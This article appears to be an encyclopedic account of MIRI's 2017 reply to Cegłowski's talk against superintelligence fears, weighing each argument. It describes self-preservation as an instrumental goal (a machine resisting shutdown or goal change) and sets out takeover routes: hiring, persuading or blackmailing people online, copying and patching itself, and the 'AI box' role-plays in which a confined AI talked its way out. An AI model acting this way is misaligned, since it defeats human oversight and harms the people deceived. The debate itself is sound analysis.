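# MIRI's point-by-point reply to Cegłowski's "The Idea That Eats Smart People"

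## What did Cegłowski argue, and who answered him?

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", arguing against the fear that artificial intelligence will one day destroy humanity. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Some philosophers, computer scientists and technology investors believed that such a machine could arise suddenly and prove fatal. Cegłowski thought their reasoning was weak and their influence on the technology industry harmful. On 13 January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a blog post restating 22 of his arguments and answering each in turn.

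### A keynote for web developers

Cegłowski founded the bookmarking site Pinboard in 2009 and runs it alone. He is a programmer and essayist, not an AI researcher, and he regularly discusses what internet companies do with the data they collect. According to the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics' short biography *Maciej Cegłowski*, he has compared large stocks of user data to the archives of the Communist secret police in his native Eastern Europe.

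Cegłowski gave the talk on 29 October 2016 as the Saturday keynote at WebCamp Zagreb (2016), a conference for software developers and designers. He spoke to working programmers, partly about the people who run their industry. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), and by 23 December a blog post, Boing Boing's *AI alarmism* (2016), had brought it to a wider readership.

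Cegłowski's target was *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered the case for worry about AI into one long argument. Cegłowski named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the people it had persuaded. In his CV he describes the talk more narrowly than its title suggests, as a critique of "hard takeoff scenarios", in which AI jumps from roughly human ability to something vastly greater too fast for anyone to react.

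The talk begins with the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei, pushed together hard enough, turn into magnesium and an alpha particle and release 17.7 million electronvolts. The physicists had to work out whether that reaction could keep itself going, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski calls the worry legitimate and considers a similar worry about a runaway machine intelligence. But the physicists could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and he thinks the study of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If so, researchers lack the theory to calculate a margin of safety as well as the theory to predict a runaway.

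### Six premises and a disaster

Before attacking Bostrom's argument Cegłowski lays it out, as six premises:

1. *Minds exist.* People think, at least some of the time, so thinking is possible.
2. *Brains are ordinary matter.* With enough knowledge, engineers could reproduce in electronics what a brain does. Cegłowski mentions two groups who would object: people who, like the physicist Roger Penrose, suspect that something extra happens at the quantum level, and religious believers who think a brain needs a soul.
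3. *Many minds are possible.* Human intelligence is a product of evolutionary history, and no physical law caps intelligence there. A cheetah looks like the fastest thing possible until someone builds a motorcycle, which evolution could reach only by first producing people.
4. *Hardware has room to improve.* Physics allows computers to become smaller and faster by several more orders of magnitude, whatever economics does to the pace.
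5. *Machines run at computer speed.* An artificial mind would work in microseconds, and it could move into a new design without going through childhood and school again.
6. *An AI will want to improve itself.* Whatever its goals, it will find it useful to redesign itself, and the improved version will then do the same. The name for this loop is recursive self-improvement.

Together, the premises imply an intelligence explosion. Once a machine reaches human level, it no longer needs people to design its successor, and the fifth premise implies that the remaining steps happen quickly. The resulting machine can model human emotions well enough to talk people into giving it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection.

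Cegłowski illustrates the idea with a robot that engineers are building to tell jokes. The early versions are barely funny, but the robot improves until the engineers start taking its advice on its own design. Then they go home for the weekend. The robot recompiles itself repeatedly, getting a little funnier and smarter each time, and works above all on the part of itself that is good at optimizing. On Monday it greets the engineers with a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who tries to communicate with it. The robot explains to the few who manage to send a plea that it has nothing against people and its goal is just to be funny. Once humanity is gone, it builds spaceships and goes looking for other species to amuse. Cegłowski admits that this is a caricature, and says he tells it to vaccinate his audience against the idea.

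By themselves, the six premises imply only that a machine would become very intelligent very quickly. Explaining the deaths also requires an account of what the machine would try to do, which Cegłowski gives after the list. He says that AIs in these scenarios are evil by default, just as a plant on an alien planet would probably be poisonous by default. Bostrom had split this part of the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper from two years before the book.

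One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a system can have any amount of that skill and still care only about counting grains of sand. He makes small exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they intend.

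The other is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some goals, called instrumental goals, are worth pursuing because they help with many others. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The joke robot shows why these recur. It doesn't value survival for its own sake, but it will tell fewer jokes if it is switched off, has its goal changed to gardening or runs out of computing power. Bostrom therefore sees danger even in a machine with a harmless-sounding aim, because people might get in its way and are made of material it could use.

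Cegłowski describes the remedy as designing a "moral fixed point", a set of humane values that stays the same through thousands of rounds of self-modification. He quotes one attempt to define those values, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that the machine act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". Cegłowski comments that someone now has to write the code.

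### The visitors in robes

He then asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes at the front door who believe that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. The householder questions them sceptically for an hour. They answer every objection, and the householder ends up utterly convinced. Yet the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

Cegłowski uses the scene to separate two ways of assessing a strange claim. Someone taking the inside view judges a claim by the content of the arguments for it, as the householder does during that hour. The outside view involves looking at what kind of claim it is, who holds it and how similar claims have fared, and on that view these people are a cult. They will have a brilliant argument for ignoring their robes, but judging that argument on its content means taking the inside view again.

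The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and originally had a more exact meaning. *Inside Outside View*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and AI, gives the example of someone who can do a fifth of a project each day and so forecasts that it will take five days, which is the inside view. The same person then recalls that every earlier project finished just before its deadline and, since this deadline is thirty days off, forecasts thirty days. This is the outside view, and here it rests on a record of past cases. Robes and beads are a different sort of evidence, but many people besides Cegłowski have stretched the phrase. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the things that people around him did in the name of the outside view, and recommended giving up the phrase because there were so many.

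The label's looseness matters for the talk because it covers two kinds of complaint. Some are that people have often expected the world to transform soon and have been wrong. Others concern what the belief does to its holders. Cegłowski opens that half of the talk by asking, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" An unflattering answer would be a reason to dislike the movement, and perhaps to keep it away from power, but it would be little evidence about whether superintelligence is coming.

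Cegłowski begins his case for distrusting an argument that one cannot fault with his own experience. When he lived in Vermont in his twenties, he often drove home from the airport at night, an hour through dark forest, listening to Art Bell interview conspiracy theorists on the radio. He would arrive terrified, or pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to take him. He concluded that he was an "incredibly persuadable person", and he says that AI scenarios give him the same feeling.

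Cegłowski found a name for the lesson in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2013). The essay starts from a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once someone has proved it to them. In the version he later reposted on Slate Star Codex, Alexander recalls nodding along and deciding only hours afterwards that it would be a terrible idea for people to have this skill. As Cegłowski retells it, the young Alexander used to read "alternative" histories by cranks and believe them, then read the rebuttal and believe that, and so on. The histories contradicted each other, so they could not all be true. Alexander concluded that his sense of being convinced was a very poor guide in this field and that he should stop acting on it.

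The inference is sound but limited. If a reader finds nine in ten false histories convincing, and nine in ten true ones, then being convinced doesn't help that reader tell which kind they are reading, and the sensible course is to fall back on whatever seemed likely beforehand. The reader's inability to tell them apart removes a reason to believe in dangerous superintelligence without adding a reason to disbelieve in it, and the same caution applies to a funny and persuasive talk on the other side. Cegłowski also extends Alexander's point to very clever people, who might think themselves exempt. He says many believers in AI risk are "freakishly smart", and wonders whether such minds are especially open to this sort of conversion and especially good at passing it on.

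The two kinds of argument are independent. Eleven arguments take the inside view and try to show that the scenario is badly reasoned. The outside arguments are for anyone who still finds the scenario persuasive, so a defender who won every exchange about premises would still have to answer Cegłowski's comparison of believers to a robed cult.

### What Cegłowski would worry about instead

Towards the end of the talk, Cegłowski says the pressing questions about machine learning are how people can use it to exploit other people, and how they can carelessly build immoral behaviour into automated systems. He argues that surveillance has become an ordinary part of life, and that the industry has built a powerful system of social control and put it in the hands of people distracted by "a crazy idea". Returning to the atomic bomb, he says it is as if the physicists had thought only about whether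 they would ignite the atmosphere and forgotten that they were also making nuclear weapons. In May 2019 he raised his concern about data collection before a US Senate committee, in testimony he published on Idle Words as *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy (Senate hearing)*.

### MIRI's reply and its author

MIRI had a stake in the argument. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its early mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, which is close to the project Cegłowski mocks. The timeline also lists two "AI box" experiments from 2002, role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He succeeded both times. By 2017 the institute worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It has since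 become much more pessimistic, and in *The Problem* it calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development.

Matthew Graves wrote the reply. MIRI announced in its February 2017 newsletter that he had joined as a staff writer and that this was his first piece for the blog. MIRI's website files the post under the name Matthew Gray, but the address of that author page contains the handle "vaniver", which Graves claims as his own in *User:Vaniver*, a profile on LessWrong's old wiki. There he describes himself as a writer at MIRI who had earlier been a data scientist and a doctoral student in operations research.

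Expert opinion was divided when he wrote. The newsletter that introduced him also reported that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed", while the World Economic Forum had thought it prudent to consider how a self-improving AI might become a superintelligence.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* has four parts. In the first, Graves identifies what he takes to be the talk's primary concern, that worry about distant dangers will distract from present misuse of AI, and a secondary one, that the worry resembles earlier predictions of an imminent transformation of the world. The second part addresses the eleven inside-view arguments, and the third addresses eleven outside-view ones. In the fourth, he discusses how people should argue about such things. He ends by asking for cruxes, which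 are propositions on which a change of mind would change one's view of the whole dispute, and offers five of his own.

Graves reaches eleven outside-view arguments only by counting the passage on alchemy, which he restates as a charge of acting too soon, before anyone understands how intelligence works. In the talk, that passage opens Cegłowski's statement of his own view and leads directly to surveillance and exploitation. Graves numbers the argument about the industry's hunger for data, which Cegłowski had already listed among his outside arguments, but not the broader charge that fear of superintelligence distracts from the present misuse of AI. He answers that charge in a paragraph of the first part, with two points. The first is that attention to one kind of danger will "probably" draw attention to related kinds. The second is that the long-term problem looks harder and so needs more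 lead time, and that if it turns out to be easy, people will have lost very little by starting early. He gives no evidence for the first point. The second assumes that starting early does little harm, but on Cegłowski's account it already harms the people who live under neglected systems.

### A correction to the sixth premise

Graves compliments Cegłowski on "doing a good job of laying out Bostrom's full argument" but corrects him on what Graves calls a minor point. Bostrom holds that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself.

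Bostrom's 2012 paper supports Graves. Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to emerge as an instrumental goal "for many types of intelligent agent", but he also describes exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent whose thinking uses a lot of resources may prefer to have less, like the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock. Cegłowski's version has some support in the text, since Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence as a claim about "almost any intelligent agent" before limiting his formal statement to "many". It is closer still to the view of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who wrote that all advanced AI systems are likely to show certain "basic drives" unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive"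 because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that nobody says people have a drive to file their tax returns, though they have good instrumental reasons to do so.

The difference is larger than "minor" suggests. If the premise covered every possible AI, a single brilliant mind with no ambition would refute it, and Cegłowski offers the example of a former roommate who spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*. That example proves little against a claim about many agents. But the weaker premise also makes disaster less automatic, because whether a machine would try to improve itself depends on its goals and circumstances. Bostrom thinks the incentive to improve itself would be very strong for an agent whose goals are fairly unbounded and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence. The joke robot, alone in the laboratory for the weekend with no upper limit on how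 funny it is supposed to be, fits that description.

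## How did the reply answer the case that superintelligence is not dangerous?

Cegłowski made eleven arguments against the scenario itself. Graves concedes one of them, partly concedes three and rejects seven.

| Argument | Cegłowski's point | Graves's answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wooly definitions | Nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether a machine could have far more of it | Some terms are vague, but Bostrom's case doesn't trade on double meanings | Partly concedes |
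| Hawking's cat | A brilliant mind without a working body can't make a cat obey | An internet connection is enough to hire people | Rebuts |
| Einstein's cat | Even with a body, he would have to use force, not intelligence | People are easier to persuade than cats | Rebuts |
| Emus | Australian soldiers lost to flightless birds | Repeated conflict favours the more adaptive side | Rebuts |
| Slavic pessimism | People can't build a secure webcam, let alone a perfect moral code | Then nobody should try; build limited, correctable systems | Concedes |
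| Complex motivations | Complex minds will probably have complex motives | A complex system can have a simple goal | Rebuts |
| Actual AI | Progress comes from feeding data to simple networks, not from self-improvement | Perhaps, but early research is still worthwhile | Partly concedes |
| The roommate | A brilliant mind may have no ambition | Possible, but designers would have to work for it | Partly concedes |
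| Brain surgery | A densely connected mind may have no part that it can keep improving | Software can patch or copy itself | Rebuts |
| Childhood | Minds need years of contact with the world | Machines can gather many people's experience at once | Rebuts |
| Gilligan's Island | Intelligence belongs to civilizations more than to individuals | Copies of a program can form a group | Rebuts |

### Can a machine have much more intelligence?

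In the text on Idle Words, Cegłowski lists several meanings of "general intelligence", including skill at designing AI, proficiency with language and the ability to predict the future. He distrusts the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a smarter mind can imitate any lesser one, however differently the two work. He says that because people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, they don't know "if it's a quantity that can be maximized". He suggests that the human level might be a tradeoff, and that anything much smarter might sink into despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

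MIRI's post treats Cegłowski's objection as a complaint about equivocation, in which someone argues from A to B and from B to C while quietly changing what B means. Graves replies that he knows of no case where Bostrom does this, and that dropping the phrase "general intelligence" would change the debate little. That may be so, but it doesn't answer Cegłowski's question of whether much greater intelligence is possible, whatever people call it.

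Graves supplies material for an answer. People who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost every demanding mental task. Humans are better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators, although humans evolved to solve quite different problems and have no brain module for marine engineering. So some abilities are general, and they help with strategy and invention, which help with winning conflicts. Machines should also be easier than brains to redesign and enlarge.

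This is decent evidence that general ability exists and that some minds have much more of it than others. It can't rule out a tradeoff above human level, because every example falls between mouse and human. But the tradeoffs Cegłowski proposes, despair and contemplation, are failures of motivation. A mind could have either and still be extremely capable, so his suggestion depends on his later claim that complex minds have complex motives.

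### Cats, emus and a desert island

Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed, could know everything about cats and still fail to talk his own into a carrier. He expects the objection that the example is unfair, and answers that an AI would also start without a body, on a server somewhere, and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted.

Graves answers that a program could affect the physical world just by communicating. With an internet connection, it could trade shares, open an email account, hire freelancers or permanent staff, telephone people, rent computing power and copy its own code. If it needed a cat put in a carrier, it could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, as people do.

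Cegłowski also uses the cat to suggest that a machine far more intelligent than humans may be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like a cat. Graves includes this point in his summary but then discusses only bodies. He comes closest to answering it under the next argument, in which a muscular Einstein has to wrestle his cat and might lose. Graves points out that anyone with time could train the cat with rewards, and that people are easier to influence. They cooperate, and they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone can persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone. He could have added that people, unlike cats, have written an enormous amount about what they think and want.

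Cegłowski's emu example comes from the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns set out to kill the birds to help struggling farmers. The emus scattered, and the army gave up. Graves looks at a longer period, over which people went from fighting rats with clubs and cats to using traps, poison and birth control. In a footnote, he describes genetically modified mosquitoes whose males father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until too few females remain to sustain the population.

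Graves is probably right about the trend. But his answer allows that the cleverer side may lose the early rounds, and if a contest between people and machines has early rounds, people can learn from them too, unlike the emus, which had no way to study the army between engagements. The scenario would be as deadly as Bostrom's only if the machine won before anyone had adapted, and the history of rats is a poor model for that.

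Cegłowski's last argument about power draws on *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. The Professor can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Likewise, Cegłowski says, Intel's best chip designers would need centuries on a desert island to make a microchip, because the ability to do such things is spread across a civilization.

Graves replies that this "seems reversed." He suggests imagining one Einstein on each blade, a slim computer that slots into a server rack, so that a single rack holds several villages of Einsteins. Adding another means copying code, not recruiting someone. When one has an insight, the others can have it almost immediately, and all of them start with humanity's accumulated knowledge.

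Copying itself would solve an AI's shortage of colleagues, though the copies may share the same blind spots. But the stranded chip designers also lack mines, furnaces and suppliers, and a thousand more designers wouldn't provide those. Graves therefore also needs his answer about Hawking's cat, since a program that can buy supplies and hire people isn't stranded. At least at first, though, the program depends on people continuing to do business with it.

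### Learning from a million patients

In his argument from actual AI, Cegłowski says that the AI successes of his time came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. He considers a trained network opaque and sees no way to keep improving it except by retraining it on more data. Graves replies that this may be true, but that his case for starting research early rests on the problem's importance and the existence of useful work to do, not on confidence about when superintelligence will arrive. He adds in brackets that Cegłowski's claim may also not be true, but gives no reason.

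He has more to say about childhood. Cegłowski argued that a mind has to grow up by dealing with the world, where events take seconds or longer, and with people, who are slow. Among animals, he said, the more intelligent ones take longer to develop, so an AI might need decades of babysitting. Graves recalls the managers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and doubts that it holds for machine learning. His illustration is an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years:

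20 × 250 × 20 = 100,000 visits

Graves says Britain's National Health Service (NHS) deals with about as many people in 3.6 hours as a doctor does in a 20-year career. A year contains about 2,430 such periods, which makes roughly 48,700 years of medical experience. Graves rounds this to fifty thousand.

The 3.6-hour figure matches an old claim that the NHS treats a million people every 36 hours. *Activity in the NHS*, from the health think tank The King's Fund, traces that claim to work from nearly twenty years earlier and puts the current figure at 2.5 million contacts. At that rate, 100,000 contacts take less than an hour and a half, and a year's data is worth 120,000 doctor-years. But many of those contacts are with nurses, physiotherapists or people answering telephones, so the comparison with a doctor is loose.

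The example works because one system can follow all the patients at once, even though each still recovers at a human pace. But the system has only what somebody wrote in the notes, and it learns less from the ten-thousandth ordinary case of flu than from the tenth. Reading about other doctors' decisions also doesn't give it practice in making its own. Graves has a good answer to the claim that learning from the world must take decades, but doesn't answer the observation about animals.

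### The AlphaGo mistake

Graves's other example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He says it had probably played about as many training games as Lee, but was about two years old, while Lee was 33. If so, the program learned as much as a champion from about the same amount of practice.

The number is badly wrong. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the version that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, the previous October. They trained it in three stages:

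1. A network learned to predict human moves from 28.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. This took about three weeks.
2. The network then played earlier versions of itself, in 10,000 batches of 128 games. That is 1.28 million games, in one day.
3. Another network learned to judge who was winning, from more than 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. Training it took a week.

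The human games alone far outnumber those any professional meets in a lifetime, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. DeepMind also retrained AlphaGo several times before the match with Lee. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) estimated that by then AlphaGo had effectively learned from 100 million games or more, against about 50,000 in Lee's life, a ratio of about 2,000 to one. That paper came out nine months before Graves's reply. The mistake is easy to make, since Google DeepMind itself, in its popular account, says AlphaGo played itself only "thousands of times".

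With the number corrected, the example supports Cegłowski. Lake and colleagues used it to argue that people learn much more from much less experience, and they found it impressive that Lee could compete at all. AlphaGo seems to fit Cegłowski's description of actual AI, since it makes up for inefficient learning with an enormous amount of experience.

The point about speed still holds. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reported that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that taught itself, generated 4.9 million games in three days. At that rate, it played as many games about every 45 minutes as Lee had in his life. A learner that needs more practice can still overtake one that needs less if it can practice fast enough. This is possible in Go because the computer knows the rules exactly and can play both sides. Cegłowski was talking about the world outside games, where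 nobody can run a patient's illness at a thousand times its normal speed, so the doctor is the better of Graves's two examples.

### Does a tangled mind have a part to improve?

Cegłowski argues that a hard takeoff requires some feature of the AI that it can repeatedly optimize, each time becoming better at self-improvement. He can't find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are "massively interconnected", he says, and artificial minds may be too.

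Graves's restatement keeps the point about brain surgery but leaves out the one about interconnection. He replies that humans and machines differ in an obvious way. A person who invents a better neuron probably can't install it, but a program might discover that it can run its neural network faster with bitshifts, which move binary digits left or right, than with multiplication. It can then patch itself and restart, or copy its code to build a "child" agent. He expects many improvements to be general, since better hardware lets a system tackle larger problems and a better learning algorithm lets it master new subjects faster.

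The bitshift example answers more of the objection than Graves seems to notice. Using bitshifts speeds up the whole network without anyone needing to know what each part does, so tangled wiring is no obstacle. A better learning algorithm also avoids the problem, because developers can use it to train a new network without examining the old one.

But both examples show a single improvement, and Cegłowski asked about repeated improvement. Suppose the first patch makes a system 10% faster, and each later patch brings half the percentage gain of the one before. However many patches follow, the system will never be more than about 21% faster. For an explosion, the gains can't keep shrinking like this. Each improvement has to make the next one easier to find, by enough to offset the loss of the easy ones already found. Graves cites the use of computer chips to design better chips as a loop that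 has already done well, and expects machine learning to follow. But that loop includes engineers and factories, so its success doesn't show that a program could keep improving itself alone over a weekend.

### Poetry or paperclips

The next dispute is over what the machine would do with its intelligence. Cegłowski rejects the orthogonality thesis and the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He says complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means, so he expects the maximizer to spend its time writing poems about paperclips.

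Graves separates a mind's understanding from its goals. For example, a corporation that tries to maximize its net present value (the value today of its expected future earnings) has a simple aim but a very complicated organization. He then imagines an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory. It scores each plan by the number of paperclips it expects to result, so it picks the factory. An elaborate argument for poetry would change the agent's choice only if it changed those estimates. Greater intelligence makes the estimates more accurate without changing the scoring rule.

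The example shows that a brilliant mind with a trivial goal is logically possible. But Cegłowski's claim was about what is likely, and the example can't show that engineers are likely to build such a mind, because it assumes an agent with a fixed rule. Graves makes a better point almost in passing, that complex or changing goals needn't be humane. A machine that wrote poems about paperclips would have an instrumental reason to stay switched on, just as one that manufactured them would, and its literary interests would give it no reason to care about people.

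Graves is more receptive to Cegłowski's example of a brilliant, idle roommate. He agrees that humans aren't maximizers, and takes this to suggest that designers could build AI for limited tasks. He doesn't expect this to happen by default, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". To specify a maximizer, a designer needs a way of scoring outcomes and an instruction to choose the plan with the highest expected score. A machine told to make a hundred paperclips can keep working after the hundredth if it is maximizing the probability that a hundred exist, because it can always count them again or build a better counting machine. To make it stop, the designer must also define how sure is sure enough and which side effects are too large.

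Graves adds that companies profit from systems that solve more problems more quickly, and that nobody will pay for a perfect *World of Warcraft* player that does nothing else. A firm might also lose money or fall behind its competitors if it accepted limits for the sake of safety.

AlphaGo complicates the claim about laziness. As Silver and colleagues explain, it resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below 10%, so its designers could easily specify when it should give up. But a Go game ends and has no side effects, whereas the designer of a machine that acts in the world would have to specify when its task ends and prevent side effects. A network trained to score well also won't necessarily maximize anything when it is used, even though Graves is right that the mathematics of game theory, economics and AI describes agents as maximizers of some quantity.

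### A secure webcam and a first attempt

Cegłowski's "Slavic pessimism" argument starts from the fact that people "can't even build a secure webcam". He cites Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where somebody exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. He says that even code that experts have audited and people have used for years can hide crippling errors. He then asks how anyone could write a perfect moral code for a machine that will rewrite itself thousands of times, with only one chance to get it right.

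Graves answers, "This is a good reason not to try to do that." He wants developers to avoid needing to "solve ethics" or get everything right at the first attempt. He says they should give advanced systems limited tasks, find ways to measure and reduce a system's impact, and make it corrigible, so that people can correct it or shut it down. This concession is sensible, since a mistake in a limited task does less harm than a mistake in a permanent moral code. But Graves has also said that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The same people who can't secure a webcam would have to make corrigibility overcome that incentive.

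Software remains about as bad as Cegłowski said. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens by saying that most of it is "riddled with bugs", which AI can now easily find and exploit. It also reports progress on a remedy called formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Working with its partner Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and in the process Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

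According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. So "we can't build anything right" is now too strong for properties that somebody can state exactly, such as "does not crash". Nobody has stated "does what people would want" that exactly, so it can't yet be proved.

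MIRI also later became more pessimistic about first attempts. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone if it goes wrong. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but not from a mistake on that try. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Like Graves, they don't ask for a complete solution to ethics in these works. But in their view, limited tasks and corrigibility also have to work the first time, whereas Graves had offered them as ways to avoid depending on a perfect first attempt.

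That brings MIRI close to Cegłowski's premise that people are incompetent, but not to his conclusion. He listed this "Slavic pessimism" among his reasons to doubt that superintelligence threatens humanity, but it supports that doubt only if incompetence also stops people from building a superintelligence. If they can build one but can't make it safe, their failure to make a secure webcam is a reason to be afraid.

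## How did the reply answer the criticism of the believers themselves?

Cegłowski's other eleven arguments concern what belief in superintelligence does to people and to the technology industry. Graves concedes one of them, partly concedes three and rebuts four. He only partly answers another and misses the point of two.

| Argument | Cegłowski's point | Graves's answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
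| Grandiosity | Huge stakes times tiny probabilities make all other work look pointless | Pivotal times have happened before, and this may be one | Misses |
| Megalomania | Believers want to take over the world before a machine does | Developers should start with modest goals | Partly concedes |
| Transhuman voodoo | Nanotechnology, immortality and galactic conquest come with the belief | People can hold these beliefs separately | Rebuts |
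| Religion 2.0 | The AI is a substitute for God | Medicine also promises to heal the sick; look at arguments and results | Rebuts |
| Comic book ethics | A few lone heroes must save the world | More people should join in, and with luck it will become normal research | Partly concedes |
| Simulation fever | Believers conclude that they live in a simulation | That is doubtful, and irrelevant to AI safety | Rebuts |
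| Data hunger | Believers want to collect everyone's data | This has nothing to do with alignment | Misses |
| String theory for programmers | Nobody can test the ideas by experiment | True, and a huge problem | Concedes |
| Incentivizing crazy | Wilder ideas earn more credibility | Researchers prefer Bostrom to wilder futurists | Rebuts |
| AI cosplay | Believers imitate the scheming machine they imagine | Treating people as pawns is wrong, but believers may be no worse than other programmers | Partly concedes |
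| The alchemists | Nobody understands the mind yet | Building a problem-solver may not require understanding consciousness | Partly rebuts |

### Tiny probabilities and modest goals

In the text on Idle Words, Cegłowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom turns the happiness of each future life into a teardrop of joy, and has the tears refill the Earth's oceans every second for an unimaginably long time. Cegłowski calls the reasoning that follows from such numbers a "parlor trick". To take invented figures, suppose a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²⁰ future lives:

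10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹

The project would save 100 billion lives on average, more than ten times the number of people alive today, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. By this reckoning, it matters more than ending malaria, poverty and war together. Cegłowski says people living under communism heard the same argument, that the future had to come first, whenever they asked why everything was broken.

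Graves agrees that people should start out doubting that they live at a pivotal time, but points to four earlier ones listed by the economist Robin Hanson: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, agriculture and industry. With enough evidence, he says, people could reasonably conclude that they are living through another. He may be right, but he doesn't address the multiplication.

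A better answer would have been that the probability may not be tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million, not counting anyone not yet born. Cegłowski could still dispute the 5%, but he would then be back to arguing from the inside view about how likely the disaster is.

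On megalomania, Graves agrees that overambitious developers would be dangerous. He repeats his advice to start by giving a machine limited tasks, but this doesn't answer Cegłowski's complaint about what the believers want for themselves.

Cegłowski develops that complaint under "AI cosplay", which he considers the most harmful social effect of the belief. Bostrom listed six skills a machine would need to take over the world, including strategizing, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski says believers in Silicon Valley seem to be following the same list, and his favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. He also reports that some self-described rationalists call people they consider ineffective "non player characters", after the background figures in video games.

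Graves agrees that treating people as pawns is hazardous, but doubts that people interested in alignment do it more than other engineers. He adds that nobody would base the nuclear security budget on how much they admired the temperament of Leó Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb. This is a fair reply about the value of safety research, but Cegłowski was concerned with who should control the technology, and temperament matters more to that question.

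Graves defends alignment researchers, whereas Cegłowski had executives and investors in mind. The difference matters most for Cegłowski's argument about data hunger, which is that someone who expects AI to come from data will want to collect as much of it as possible, in as raw a form as possible. Graves asks how changing their mind about superintelligence would change anyone's view of ethical data collection. Perhaps it wouldn't for a researcher who only wants future machines to be safe, but an executive who thinks humanity's future depends on his company building superintelligence first has a new excuse for surveillance.

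Cegłowski's cure for this is "better scifi", above all the novels of the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Graves answers in a footnote with a passage from Lem's *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character predicts that two rival powers will hand their military planning to electronic brains, and that each brain will first demand its own expansion. Graves notes that Lem may not have shared this view. The passage resembles Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources, although Lem's brains grow because governments in an arms race keep giving them resources.

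Graves answers the comparison to alchemists less fully. Cegłowski calls consciousness the most important clue to how minds work, and Graves replies that a machine might pursue goals flexibly without being conscious. This doesn't address Cegłowski's other claim, that researchers are badly mistaken about many things and don't know which. Graves could have used the comparison to argue that people can be harmed by things they don't understand, since the alchemists had no modern chemistry and, as Cegłowski himself mentions, the mercury still poisoned them.

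### Two clowns and an agronomist

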